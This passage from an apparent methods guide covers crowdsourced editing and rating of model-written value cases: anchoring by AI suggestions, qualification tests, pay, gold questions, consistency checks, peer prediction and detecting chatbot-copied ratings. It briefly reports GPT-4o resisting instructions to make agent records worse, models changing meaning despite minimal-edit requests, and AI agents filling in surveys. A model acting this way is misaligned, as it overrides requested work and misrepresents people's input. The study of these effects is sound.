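Liu and colleagues had good reason to be strict, because many revisions greatly simplified the example and brought back patterns from older, handwritten datasets. In one such dataset, a program given only the second sentence guessed the label correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In WANLI, the figure was 41.6%. Workers who edit cases could introduce similar patterns. If they often added "I will talk to a lawyer anyway" to cases where they liked the specific answer, a system might learn to rely on that sentence and ignore the facts.

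Requiring two revisions suits a dataset of 100,000 similar examples, where losing a good edit does little harm, but not a repository that starts from 33 seed cases. If one worker notices that the owner never said what data the company sells, and the other doesn't, this rule discards the more careful worker's edit. It would be better to ask another worker whether the edit is an improvement.

More labellers can't settle every disagreement. Liu and colleagues took 80 examples that the two workers had labelled differently, and two of the researchers relabelled them. The two researchers agreed with each other only 49% of the time. In one example, they had to decide whether a crime rate dropping by "almost half" contradicts the claim that it hasn't dropped by half. Either answer is defensible. The researchers decided not to pay for a third worker's opinion and left such examples in the dataset.

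### How much editing newer drafts need

People still find a lot to correct in model-written cases, though models have improved since GPT-3. For *PlanningBench* (2026), reviewers sorted model-written planning problems into four groups: ready to use, in need of small edits, in need of missing or corrected source information, and beyond repair. In the batch the paper reports, 86.15% belonged to the first two groups, 13.85% needed source information, such as a missing rule, and reviewers discarded none.

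*DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark about disaster management, found factual errors in 15% to 20% of drafts and ambiguous wording in 10% to 15%. In about a quarter of the multiple-choice drafts, the wrong options weren't plausible alternatives. Human experts rewrote at least 80% of the answers to open-ended questions.

The amount of editing can also depend on what the model has to write. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), GPT-4o altered records of AI agents at work, and people could accept, edit or reject the results. People edited 14 of the 16 records that the model had to make worse, but only 2 of the 16 that it had to make better. The paper attributes most of the difference to GPT-4o's safety training. In a case about a violent house guest, a model could similarly make the violence milder than the dimension requires. The result would be fluent and plausible, so a worker would notice the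 problem only by checking how dangerous the guest still is.

Editors may make heavy changes even when told to edit lightly. In Artemova, Lucas and colleagues' *Beemo* (2024), 25 experienced editors corrected 2,187 language model responses, and lead editors checked every submission. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each response, but the editors changed about 70% on average. Some editors explained that rewriting a whole section can be easier than repairing parts of it, though they said the core content stayed the same.

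Heavy rewriting is a reasonable way to improve a summary, but it is riskier for a synthetic case, which is supposed to differ from another case in only one respect. Someone who rewrites 70% of the mobile game message may keep the core content but change how much the user seems to know about the law.

### Critiques by people, rewriting by a model

A project could instead have people point out faults and a model make the changes. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) tested this at Microsoft with responses to questions about companies' finances and strategy.

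1. Three language models answered each of 520 questions.
2. Finance professionals compared the three answers, chose the best and wrote what they liked and what they would improve. In total, 411 people gave 3,853 evaluations.
3. A model condensed the comments on each answer into themes and revised the answer accordingly. It had to check whether an answer already contained a suggested improvement before adding it.
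4. In a separate version, the model saw only which answer had won the vote and worked out for itself what to improve.

Another 100 professionals then rated the results for 50 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which version was which. The original winners averaged 6.87, the versions based on comments 7.33 and the versions based on votes 7.29. The gains over the originals were statistically significant, but the difference between the two methods wasn't. One reason the written comments added little to the votes on average may be that about a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or had at most five words.

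Weak answers gained up to 4 points after revision, while the strongest originals, rated 9 or 10, lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues report a correlation of −0.90 between an answer's original rating and its gain. Part of this correlation comes from how gain is calculated, because an original rated too high by chance also appears to gain less. The correlation would be about −0.71 even if the ratings before and after revision were unrelated and equally spread. Still, the original had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions, so revising every answer is a bad policy.

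The 50 questions were those on which the professionals had agreed most about the best answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method works when experts prefer different answers, as they usually do in disputed cases.

A larger problem is that Ling and colleagues edited responses, which should be as good as possible, while a case should be realistic. The owner of the mobile game asks a vague question because laypeople write that way. Using a model to improve the question will probably make it more precise and better informed, the same fault that GPT-4's drafts had.

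### Edits that change the question

Models can change the meaning of a text even when told not to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original drafts and comments to three recent models and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

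The students made smaller changes in meaning, and in many different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars. In a supposed grammar edit, a model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

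An editing mistake could reverse the facts of a case. "We don't share data with our ad providers" and "Our ad providers don't share data with us" use nearly the same words but raise different legal questions. If a model rewrites a sentence because a worker called it clumsy, someone has to compare the new sentence with the old one.

The tendency to edit in one direction also reduces variety. All three of GPT-4's mobile game drafts end by asking about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. Each question seems fine by itself, so a worker who sees only one draft has no reason to change it. The facts can also become less varied. In WANLI, 46% of the places mentioned were in the United States, compared with 26% in the dataset that supplied GPT-3's examples. A similar shift in legal cases could leave out whole bodies of law. Someone on the project therefore needs to look at the cases as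 a set, for instance by counting how many mention each country or end with the same question.

People may also edit too little because a draft reads well. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked researchers to edit abstracts so that reviewers would accept them for an imaginary conference. When the researchers didn't know who had written an abstract, they changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones, and they often found the AI's text more readable. Those with a PhD edited the AI's text more heavily. Reviewers accepted both kinds of abstract at similar rates, so the light editing doesn't seem to have done much harm there.

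A longer list of changes isn't a sign of better work either. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which analyses edits to the same set of abstracts, concludes that extensive changes to AI-written text are often ineffective. A model's help mostly benefited the lowest-scoring abstracts, much as in the study by Ling and colleagues. But reviewers judge whether an abstract is good enough to publish, not whether it differs from another abstract in exactly one fact. A well-written draft of a case can still fail on that point.

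### How a model's suggestion affects workers

A worker who edits a draft starts from the model's version of the case. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how strongly such a starting point affects people, using labels instead of drafts. In their preregistered experiment, 410 workers read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes applied. The main dataset had 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York, with 20 possible labels. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen, either as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

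| Share of GPT-4's labels that workers also chose | At least three of five workers | All five workers |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 40% | 8% |
| With GPT-4's suggestions | 81% to 87% | 28% to 38% |

The resulting labels could change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, a majority of workers found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when they had GPT-4's list.

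Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers who didn't see suggestions, so they hadn't stopped reading altogether. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't make them noticeably more sceptical.

The experiment shows that agreement among people who saw the same suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion was right. It doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because workers with 20 labels to consider may have overlooked some that GPT-4 correctly pointed out. Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels, using a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against workers who had seen no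 suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions.

Editing a draft differs from choosing labels, so the size of the effect may differ, but the risk is similar. Two workers who read the same GPT-4 draft may both accept its question about privacy laws because it seems reasonable, even though neither would have written it for a layperson. Their agreement would then reflect the draft they shared.

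A project could measure this by giving some workers only the seed case and the fact to change, and asking them to write the variation. If their versions keep the seed case's vague question and the edited drafts don't, the drafts are influencing the editors. The project could also plant faults in some drafts, such as saying that a company collects no data and also that it sells the data, and count how many the workers fix. Obvious contradictions would mostly identify workers who aren't reading, so some faults should be subtler, such as making the user better informed than in the seed case.

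### Checking an edit

Checks on edits have to examine what the case says and how people respond to it, because comparing the wording of two edits doesn't show whether workers agree. Suppose two workers both want to make clear that children play the game. One adds "Most of our players are under 13", and the other adds "We make games for primary schools." The edits share almost no words but convey the same fact. Two other edits can differ only by the word "not" and describe opposite situations.

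A second worker can judge whether the edit is acceptable. They should see the seed case, the intended change, the draft and the edited version, without being told which of the last two is which. The worker can then accept a version, suggest a correction or reject both. It also helps to ask what kind of correction is needed, as the reviewers for *PlanningBench* did, because a spelling mistake and a missing fact need different responses. The draft may still influence the second worker, so acceptance shouldn't be the only check.

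Another worker, who hasn't seen the seed case and doesn't know the intended change, can test whether the dimension still differs. For the mobile game, the worker would read only the edited message and answer "Do the ad providers share data with the company?" with "yes", "no" or "can't tell from the message". If several workers answer "can't tell from the message", the edit has failed, even if it sounds natural.

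The same workers can answer questions about details that should have stayed fixed, such as where the company operates, whether children play and what the terms of service mention. The project then compares their answers with a different group's answers about the seed case. At least one question should be about the user, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how much the user seems to know about the law. Without this question, GPT-4's draft could pass nearly every check.

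Sometimes two edits differ even though both pass all the checks and neither worker has made a mistake. One worker may add that most players are children, while another adds that the company is nearly bankrupt. Each fact seems important to the worker who added it, and the experts may not have thought of the second one. The project would lose this information if it picked one edit at random or merged both into a single message. It can instead keep the edits as separate cases and let other workers judge whether either fact changes which response is appropriate.

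### Why higher agreement isn't enough

If workers disagreed about the responses because the case lacked a fact, a good edit should increase agreement. But agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to the case's quality, so a rise alone doesn't show that the edit improved the case.

The edit may have made the case easier. Suppose a worker adds this sentence to the mobile game message: "We have already hired a lawyer, and I only want some background reading." People who objected that a chatbot shouldn't replace a lawyer no longer have a reason to, and all seven workers may accept the specific answer. The message is clear and realistic, but the edit removed a disagreement about values by dropping the question of what a chatbot should tell an owner who has no lawyer.

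Agreement can also rise by chance, especially if the project sends its most disputed cases to be edited. If the public is evenly divided on a case and five workers have split 3 to 2, five new workers may well split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 on the same text, so an edit that did nothing would appear to have worked. To rule this out, the project can randomly assign new workers to judge either the edited or the unedited version, at the same time and with the same responses.

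The edit probably cleared up a misunderstanding if agreement rises only for the edited version, the other details stayed the same, and workers no longer mention conflicting assumptions in their reasons. Without that evidence, the project can't tell whether the edit fixed a misunderstanding or just made the case easier.

A good edit can lower agreement among workers. In the invented ratings for the mobile game, six of the seven workers gave the specific answer a 4 or 5 when they read GPT-4's draft, but only four did after the edit. The draft had hidden a disagreement by making the user sound like someone who could handle legal information. The disagreement reappeared when the edit made the user sound like the layperson who had asked the question.

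## Selecting, paying and checking workers

Before seven workers judge an edited case, the project has to choose them, set their pay and decide how to check their work. These controls filter out careless ratings, but they can also exclude people whose views the ratings are supposed to include. The table lists the controls in the order a worker encounters them.

| Control | Fault it catches | People or views it can remove |
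|---|---|---|
| Platform filter | Poor command of the language, a history of rejected work | Newcomers, second-language speakers, people whom earlier clients rejected unfairly |
| Qualification test | Misunderstanding of the task | People whose taste differs from the test writers' |
| Pay | Rushing to reach a decent wage | Slow or thorough readers, if the price per item is too low |
| Comprehension check | Misread instructions | People who read an ambiguous question another way |
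| Attention check | Clicking without reading | Careful people who miss one odd line |
| Gold question | Errors about the item | Everyone who disagrees with the key, if the key is an opinion |
| Monitoring | Carelessness that starts later | Undecided people and people with unusual taste |
| Bonus | Low effort on hard items | Dissenters, if the bonus rewards agreement |
| Exclusion | Bad work that slipped past the other controls | Anyone whom an earlier check misjudged |

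### Platform filters and the qualification test

Recruitment platforms let a project decide who can see its task. Schroeder and colleagues admitted only Prolific users who lived in the US or the UK, spoke English as their first language, had attended at least some college and had an approval rating of 95% or more. This rating is the share of a worker's past submissions that clients accepted.

The language filter suits a task that depends on small differences in meaning. The college filter would be harder to defend for a repository of legal cases, because people without a degree are probably more likely to ask a chatbot for legal advice when they can't afford a lawyer. The approval filter can be unfair to people with short records. A worker with 50 submissions and three rejections has a rating of 94% and never sees the task, even if all three rejections came from one careless client.

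AlpacaFarm shows how a qualification test can select workers who share the researchers' opinions. Dubois and colleagues built the test from pairs of responses by an early language model. The project's five student authors all judged the same set of pairs and kept 25 on which most of them agreed. They then hired the 16 workers whose answers best matched their own. When five people choose between two responses, at least three always choose the same one, so a bare majority is little evidence that a question has a correct answer, unless the authors counted "better" and "slightly better" as different answers.

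Suppose 20 of the 25 questions test whether workers spot obvious mistakes, and the other five test whether they share the authors' preference for long answers over short ones. A careful worker who prefers short answers gets the first 20 right and the last five wrong, scoring 80%. A less careful worker who prefers long answers misses three mistakes and scores 88%. If only one place is left, the less careful worker gets it.

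Dubois and colleagues also compared workers with GPT-4 during the project. GPT-4 agreed with human workers about 65% of the time, roughly as often as the workers agreed with each other, but it agreed with one worker only about 50% of the time. The researchers stopped working with this worker and deleted their labels. It is reasonable to suspect carelessness, since random clicking would produce the same figure, but so would a careful worker who agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of pairs that differ in accuracy and 20% of an equal number that differ in style. Asking the worker to judge a few dozen pairs again would have helped distinguish these explanations.

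### Pay

Dubois and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour. They estimated that each pair would take at most a minute, so they paid 25 cents per pair. They paid the same rate for the qualification round, plus 50 cents for reading the guidelines. Paying for the qualification round presumably brings in people who can't afford to take a test unpaid.

A price per item also rewards speed. At 25 cents a pair, a worker who takes two minutes earns $7.50 an hour, while one who clicks after 20 seconds earns $45. If a project sets its price by the median time in a pilot, half the workers will earn less than the promised rate, and these will be the slower and perhaps more thorough readers. The judgement task has this problem because a numbered list of legal strategies takes much longer to read than a content warning, and workers can take extra cases for more money. Schroeder and colleagues aimed for $12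 an hour and raised the payment when the work took longer than they had first estimated.

There is little direct evidence that better pay improves ratings. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 127 whose comments on the effects of chatbot use they analysed, only two said that workers use chatbots less when the pay is fair, the task is meaningful or the time allowed is realistic. This is plausible, but it is only their opinion. A proper test would randomly assign workers different pay rates for the same cases, then compare how well they know the facts of each case and how consistently they repeat their ratings.

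### Comprehension and attention checks

A comprehension check tests whether a worker understands the form. In the judgement task, a useful question would be "If you think a response is very likely to harm someone, which number do you choose?" This catches workers who have the harm scale backwards. The mistake is easy to correct, so the project can explain the scale and let them try again.

An attention check tests whether a worker is reading at all, often with an instruction such as "Choose 4 for this question." The correct answer doesn't depend on the worker's values, so the check should rarely exclude people for their opinions. But it looks different from the rest of the task, so workers can learn to spot it while skimming everything else.

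*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) compares these instructions with real gold questions, which look like ordinary items. In an experiment on Prolific with pairs of AI responses, the real gold questions separated good workers from bad ones better. The study measured a worker's quality by agreement with the dataset's labels on the other questions, so the result shows that workers who agree with the key on some pairs tend to agree with the labels on others. Some workers who failed the gold questions may have been careful but had different preferences.

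The study chooses its gold questions by certainty, which can be estimated from a reward model's confidence in its preferred response. This is risky for questions about values, because reward models are often confident about response pairs on which workers disagree, so a disputed opinion could be treated as the correct answer.

### Gold questions about facts

A gold question for a value task should ask about the facts of the case. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked people to imagine working in customer service for a shirt company that accepts returns only in original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, and 72.7% of respondents said they would process the return. If a project used the majority answer as the key, it would fail more than a quarter of its workers for being strict about a rule. It could instead ask whether the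 shirt was torn before or after the customer received it, which strict and lenient workers would answer the same way.

The next table applies this idea to the mobile game.

| Question | Suitable as a gold question? |
|---|---|
| Do the company's terms of service mention the sale of user data? | Yes, because the message says that they do |
| Does the message say whether children play the game? | Yes, because it plainly doesn't |
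| Which response names particular laws? | Yes, because only the specific answer does |
| Could the list of laws mislead the owner? | No, because workers can reasonably expect different things of the owner |
| Is the specific answer appropriate? | No, because this is the opinion the project wants to collect |

Project staff can build such questions in four steps.

1. They pick a fact that the message or a response either states or clearly leaves out.
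2. They try the question on people who disagree about the response. If these people also disagree about the fact, and for a good reason, staff drop the question.
3. They ask it after the worker has rated the responses. A question about children could otherwise make workers think about children when they rate.
4. They vary the fact from case to case, so that workers can't look for one sentence and skip the rest.

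The pass mark matters too. Suppose each question offers "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and a careful worker answers correctly 95% of the time.

| Pass mark | Careful workers who fail | Random clickers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 4 | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| 3 out of 4 | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| 6 out of 8 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Requiring a perfect score on a short test removes nearly one in five careful workers. An eight-question test that allows two mistakes rejects far fewer of them and catches almost as many people who click through without reading. Slow readers and second-language speakers may still fail more often, so staff should check who fails. Factual questions also miss workers who paste everything into a chatbot, because a chatbot can easily find a fact in a short message.

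### Monitoring workers during the project

A worker who passes every early check may later stop reading the responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to detect this in workers who choose between pairs of responses. An expert can judge some of the same pairs, or the worker can judge some pairs twice without being told.

In their model, a worker judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The chance of a match, either with the expert or with the worker's own earlier answer, is

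$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ shows how much a match reveals about the worker's care. For repeated pairs, $c$ depends on how often careful workers repeat their choice. For the expert check, it depends on how divided people are. If 70% of people prefer response A, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to prefer it, $c$ is $4 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The table compares a worker who is careful on 95% of pairs with one who is careful on 80%.

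| Check | Matches, 95% careful | Matches, 80% careful |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, when the public is split 70–30 | 57.6% | 56.4% |
| Repeated pairs, if careful workers repeat 99% of their choices | 96.6% | 89.2% |
| Repeated pairs, if careful workers repeat 68% of their choices | 67.1% | 64.4% |

The expert can barely tell the two workers apart. Using estimates from real preference data, Liu and colleagues found that even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 pairs per worker on three of four datasets. If a worker judges 1,000 pairs a week and the company reviews the work weekly, an expert would have to check a few hundred of those pairs each time. A company that can afford this much checking could have the experts judge all the pairs themselves.

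The advantage of repeating pairs over expert checks depends on how consistent careful workers are. In some calculations, Liu and colleagues assume that a careful worker repeats 99% of choices. By their measure, one repeated pair then gives as much information as about 275 expert checks in the 70–30 example. If the 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is normal for careful workers, one repeated pair gives only as much as about six. Repetition would still have a clear advantage, but a project that expected 99% consistency would classify nearly everyone as careless.

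Repeating a comparison to check a worker's consistency penalises people who find the two responses equally good, and it misses lazy habits that are consistent. A worker who always picks the longer response without reading either will give the same answer each time. Swapping the positions of the responses catches someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who always picks the longer response.

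Companies can't ask ordinary chatbot users to repeat their judgements, so Cai and Li propose showing them one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If fully attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who picks it 70% of the time seems fully attentive, while one who picks it 50% of the time seems to be guessing. In their main analysis, they assume that all attentive users would prefer the stronger model equally often, so someone who likes the weaker model's short answers would look careless. When this assumption fails, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for the subject of their messages. The method doesn't fit the judgement task, because no response template is "stronger" than the others before the public has judged them.

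### Bonuses for careful work

Liu and colleagues then ask how to base pay on the results of such checks. A threshold bonus is a fixed extra sum for workers who reach a set number of matches, while a linear payment adds a small amount for each match. Suppose a project shows workers 50 pairs a second time, and careful workers make the same choice 99% of the time. The project can pay $10 for at least 45 matches, or 20 cents for each match.

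| Share of pairs judged carefully | Chance of the $10 bonus | Average bonus | Average linear payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | $5.42 | $8.92 |
| 95% | 99% | $9.93 | $9.66 |
| 100% | Nearly 100% | $10.00 | $9.90 |

The bonus gives the first worker a strong reason to improve, but it gives the second worker only about 7 cents for judging the last 5% of pairs carefully, compared with 24 cents under the linear payment. The first worker also has an almost even chance of missing the bonus, and the company would have to pay more to people who dislike that risk.

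Liu and colleagues measure how much the company loses because it can't see each worker's effort directly. As the number of checked pairs $n$ grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with linear payments and $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with threshold bonuses. Going from 50 checked pairs to 500 would cut the loss to about a tenth with linear payments but only to about a quarter with bonuses. They prove that no other payment rule shrinks the loss at a faster rate than linear payments. If workers don't mind risk, a suitable linear payment removes the loss completely, however noisy the check is.

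These results come from mathematics and simulations, and nobody in the study received either kind of payment. Real workers could respond by remembering their old answers or adopting a rule that is easy to repeat. Paying for consistency also gives people a reason not to change their minds, so a project that wants considered opinions should keep this part of the pay small.

### Paying for informative answers

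Peer prediction rewards a worker for answers that help predict another worker's answers, and it needs no answer key. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to Miller and colleagues (2005). They build on a later version that gives a bonus when two workers agree on an item and subtracts a penalty when their answers to different items match.

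Suppose a project pays workers a base rate plus 10 cents when a worker's verdict on a response matches a peer's. It deducts 10 cents if her verdict on that response matches the peer's verdict on another, randomly chosen response. She and the peer both reject the specific answer to the mobile game owner, so she earns 10 cents. The peer accepted the other response, a follow-up question in the bookstore case. Her rejection doesn't match that verdict, so she keeps the 10 cents.

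The penalty removes the reward for simply giving the most common answer. In the next table, honest workers each accept 80% of responses and agree on 90% of them.

| What the worker does | Matches on the same response | Matches on different responses | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | 90% | 68% | 2.2 cents |
| Always accepts | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
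| Copies a chatbot, as the peer also does | 95% | 52% | 4.3 cents |

A worker earns more here by being honest if her peer is honest too, they both judge many similar responses, and judging carefully tells her something about the peer's verdict that she couldn't learn with less effort. The last row doesn't meet these conditions. Its two workers copy their verdicts from a chatbot that accepts 60% of responses and gives them both the same verdict 95% of the time, so they earn almost twice as much as honest workers.

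Differences in values can also make dishonesty more profitable. In the earlier example, ten workers agree on 80 responses but split 6 to 4 on 20 that name specific laws. With the same payments and randomly chosen peers, one of the four objectors earns an average of 3.7 cents per response if she is honest, but would earn 4.3 cents by pretending to share the majority's view on those 20. To estimate which answers go together, Zhang and colleagues assume that workers are alike, and these ten aren't. They note that other researchers have designed versions for workers who differ, but a project that uses the basic version on value questions rewards the minority for hiding their views.

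The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, treats minority opinions differently. A worker gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the other workers will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the workers as a group predicted. If $k$ is her answer, her score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

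where $\bar x_j$ is the actual share of workers who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is her prediction of that share, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for her answer, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The second part is highest when her predictions are exactly right. Suppose 40% of workers reject the specific answer, but the average prediction was 25%. Rejecting it earns $\ln(0.40/0.25)$, or 0.47 points, in the first part of the score. If workers predicted that 75% would accept it and only 60% did, accepting it earns −0.22.

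Workers can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who objects to a response will usually expect more objections than someone who likes it does. She therefore expects her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. The argument requires a large group in which everyone else is honest, everyone starts with the same beliefs about the public, and people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. Workers from communities that know little about each other may not meet these conditions. The method also requires workers to make a prediction for every question, and few will be able to check the formula that determines their pay.

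Neither method shows that informative answers are correct, since a mistake that careful workers share also earns money.

### How many workers submit chatbot output

The available estimates of how many crowd workers use language models concern written answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers on an Amazon Mechanical Turk summarising task relied on language models to produce text. Simone Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 34% of Prolific participants said they had used such models for open-ended questions. The second figure could be too low if some people didn't want to admit it.

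In their own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 100 of the 155 researchers had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed chatbot output. That 44% is the share of researchers who noticed it at least once, not the share of workers who use chatbots. A researcher who saw one suspicious answer in five years counts as much as one who sees them every week, and others may have missed it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed chatbot output. People who consider chatbot use a problem may also have been more willing to take part. Nine respondents reported using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

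Of the 44 researchers who noticed chatbot output, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions.

| Precaution | Share of the 31 researchers |
|---|---|
| Warning workers about chatbot use | 68% |
| Attention checks | 61% |
| Disabling copy and paste | 32% |
| CAPTCHA tasks | 19% |

All of these researchers found chatbot output despite their precautions. This doesn't prove that the precautions fail, because researchers whose precautions worked would have noticed less of it and so might not appear in the table. Velutharambath and colleagues think technical hurdles help somewhat by making chatbots less convenient, but they warn that telling workers not to use chatbots can give them the idea. They also point out that AI agents can now complete surveys without human involvement.

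The 44 researchers mostly recognised chatbot output by its writing style or by how quickly the worker finished, with 64% mentioning each sign. Both signs are ambiguous, because a person may write formal, fluent prose without a chatbot, and a worker may finish quickly by being careless. Repeated markup symbols are better evidence, though a worker can easily delete them.

The project gives workers on the refinement task a tool that drafts text with a language model, so it has to say which other uses of language models it allows. Of the 120 researchers who gave their view on acceptable use, half would accept chatbot help in some circumstances, such as polishing grammar, while 12% said it is never acceptable in crowdsourcing. Using a chatbot to correct the spelling of an edited case does little harm if the facts stay the same. But a worker who asks a chatbot to explain why she gave a refusal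 a 2 may submit a reason that was never hers, and the project would then not learn why she chose that rating.

Ratings are harder to check than text because a 4 from a chatbot looks the same as a 4 from a person. The estimates of chatbot use for summaries and open-ended answers also don't apply to ratings. Clicking a number is easier than writing, so workers have less to gain from a chatbot, but those who want to avoid reading five long responses still have a good reason to use one.

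### Detecting copied ratings

Zhang and colleagues adapt peer prediction to detect copied ratings. The project has a chatbot answer the same questions as the workers, then groups the questions by the chatbot's answers. Only comparisons within a group count. A worker gets a bonus for matching a peer's verdict on the same response and a penalty for matching the peer's verdict on a different one. Suppose the chatbot accepted two responses. A worker who copies the same chatbot will usually accept both, so she is about as likely to match a peer's verdict on one as on the other, and the bonus and penalty cancel out on average. An honest worker earns points when she and a peer agree on something that can't be predicted from the chatbot's answer.

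The method's strongest guarantee covers every form of cheating, including workers who form an opinion and then mix it with a chatbot's answer. The guarantee holds only if the project's chatbot answers account for nearly all the similarity between cheaters' answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models, and it generally failed. Even two sets of answers from the same model had similarities that a third set didn't explain.

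A weaker guarantee covers simple cheating, in which people copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. It requires honest workers' answers to resemble each other more than copiers' answers resemble those of honest workers or other copiers, after the project accounts for its own chatbot's answers. This condition held across the tested datasets when the project and the cheaters used the same model. When they used different models, the project's chatbot answers often explained much less of the similarity between cheaters and honest workers.

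The researchers then added simulated cheaters to two real datasets. One had labels for hateful, offensive or toxic content in 3,459 online comments, and the other had 10,461 comparisons between AI responses. The cheaters copied GPT-4, guessed at random or mostly gave the most common label. The table gives AUROC values for how well four scores separated the cheaters from the original workers (0.5 is no better than guessing).

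| Labels | Simple agreement | Bonus minus penalty | Dawid–Skene | Bonus minus penalty, with chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred response | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The chatbot's answers added little for the comments but a lot for preferences, the task most like judging responses to a case. They also made the method more dependable when the mix of cheaters changed. For preferences, the 10th-percentile score across trials was 0.77, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary bonus and penalty. Older methods such as Dawid–Skene often did better when all the cheaters guessed or favoured the most common label. A project may not need chatbot answers for every question, since having them for half the questions was usually enough to beat the ordinary method.

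These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The copiers and the project both used GPT-4, while real workers may use many different chatbots. The researchers also had to count every original worker as honest, although some scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult items or were also cheating. Workers judged an average of about 73 comments in one dataset and 180 comparisons in the other, far more than someone who rates one or two legal cases.

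Even with perfect data, the method can't distinguish a worker who copies the chatbot from one who sincerely agrees with it. If a sincere worker's opinions match the chatbot's answers almost every time, her ratings add nothing the project couldn't get from the chatbot, and her score falls to about zero. That score may be a fair measure of the new information she provides, but it isn't evidence that she cheated. Her ratings should still be counted if their purpose is to show how many people accept an answer.

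### Exclusion and false accusations

Of the 44 researchers who noticed chatbot output, 57% removed it from their data, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers and 16% withheld payment. Only 11% had used an automatic detector. Velutharambath and colleagues consider detectors and human impressions about equally unreliable.

The number of honest workers a project wrongly accuses depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a project checks 1,000 workers with a method that catches 80% of chatbot users and wrongly flags 10% of honest workers.

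| Task | Chatbot users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged workers who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 350 | 280 | 65 | 19% |
| Ratings | 50 | 40 | 95 | 70% |

The first row uses a rate close to the published estimates for text. The 5% in the second row is a guess, since nobody seems to know the rate for ratings. If the true rate is anywhere near that low, most accused workers will have done the work themselves.

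A wrongly accused worker may lose the payment for that task and access to later ones, because a rejection lowers the approval rating that other projects use as a filter. The project can leave suspect data out of its main results without rejecting the work, and can still pay the worker and offer them a chance to explain. It can reject work only when there is clear evidence, such as wrong answers to most of the factual questions.

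In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, and the researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers. They still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. A short paid test with factual questions would have cost less if it had caught most of these workers early.

Staff should decide on the exclusion rules before they see the ratings, then report the results with and without the excluded workers. Suppose 60 of 100 workers accept the specific answer to the mobile game owner and 40 reject it. The project removes 20 workers as suspicious, including 16 who rejected the answer, and support among the remaining 80 rises to 70%. If those 16 clicked at random, the new figure is better. But if they answered the questions about the message correctly and gave the same rating a week later,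 there is little reason to think they were careless, and the project should put them back.

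## Comparing crowd ratings with experts and language models

A worker who passes every check reads carefully and answers consistently, but her ratings may still be wrong. Researchers check for such errors by comparing crowd ratings with those of experts or, increasingly, language models.

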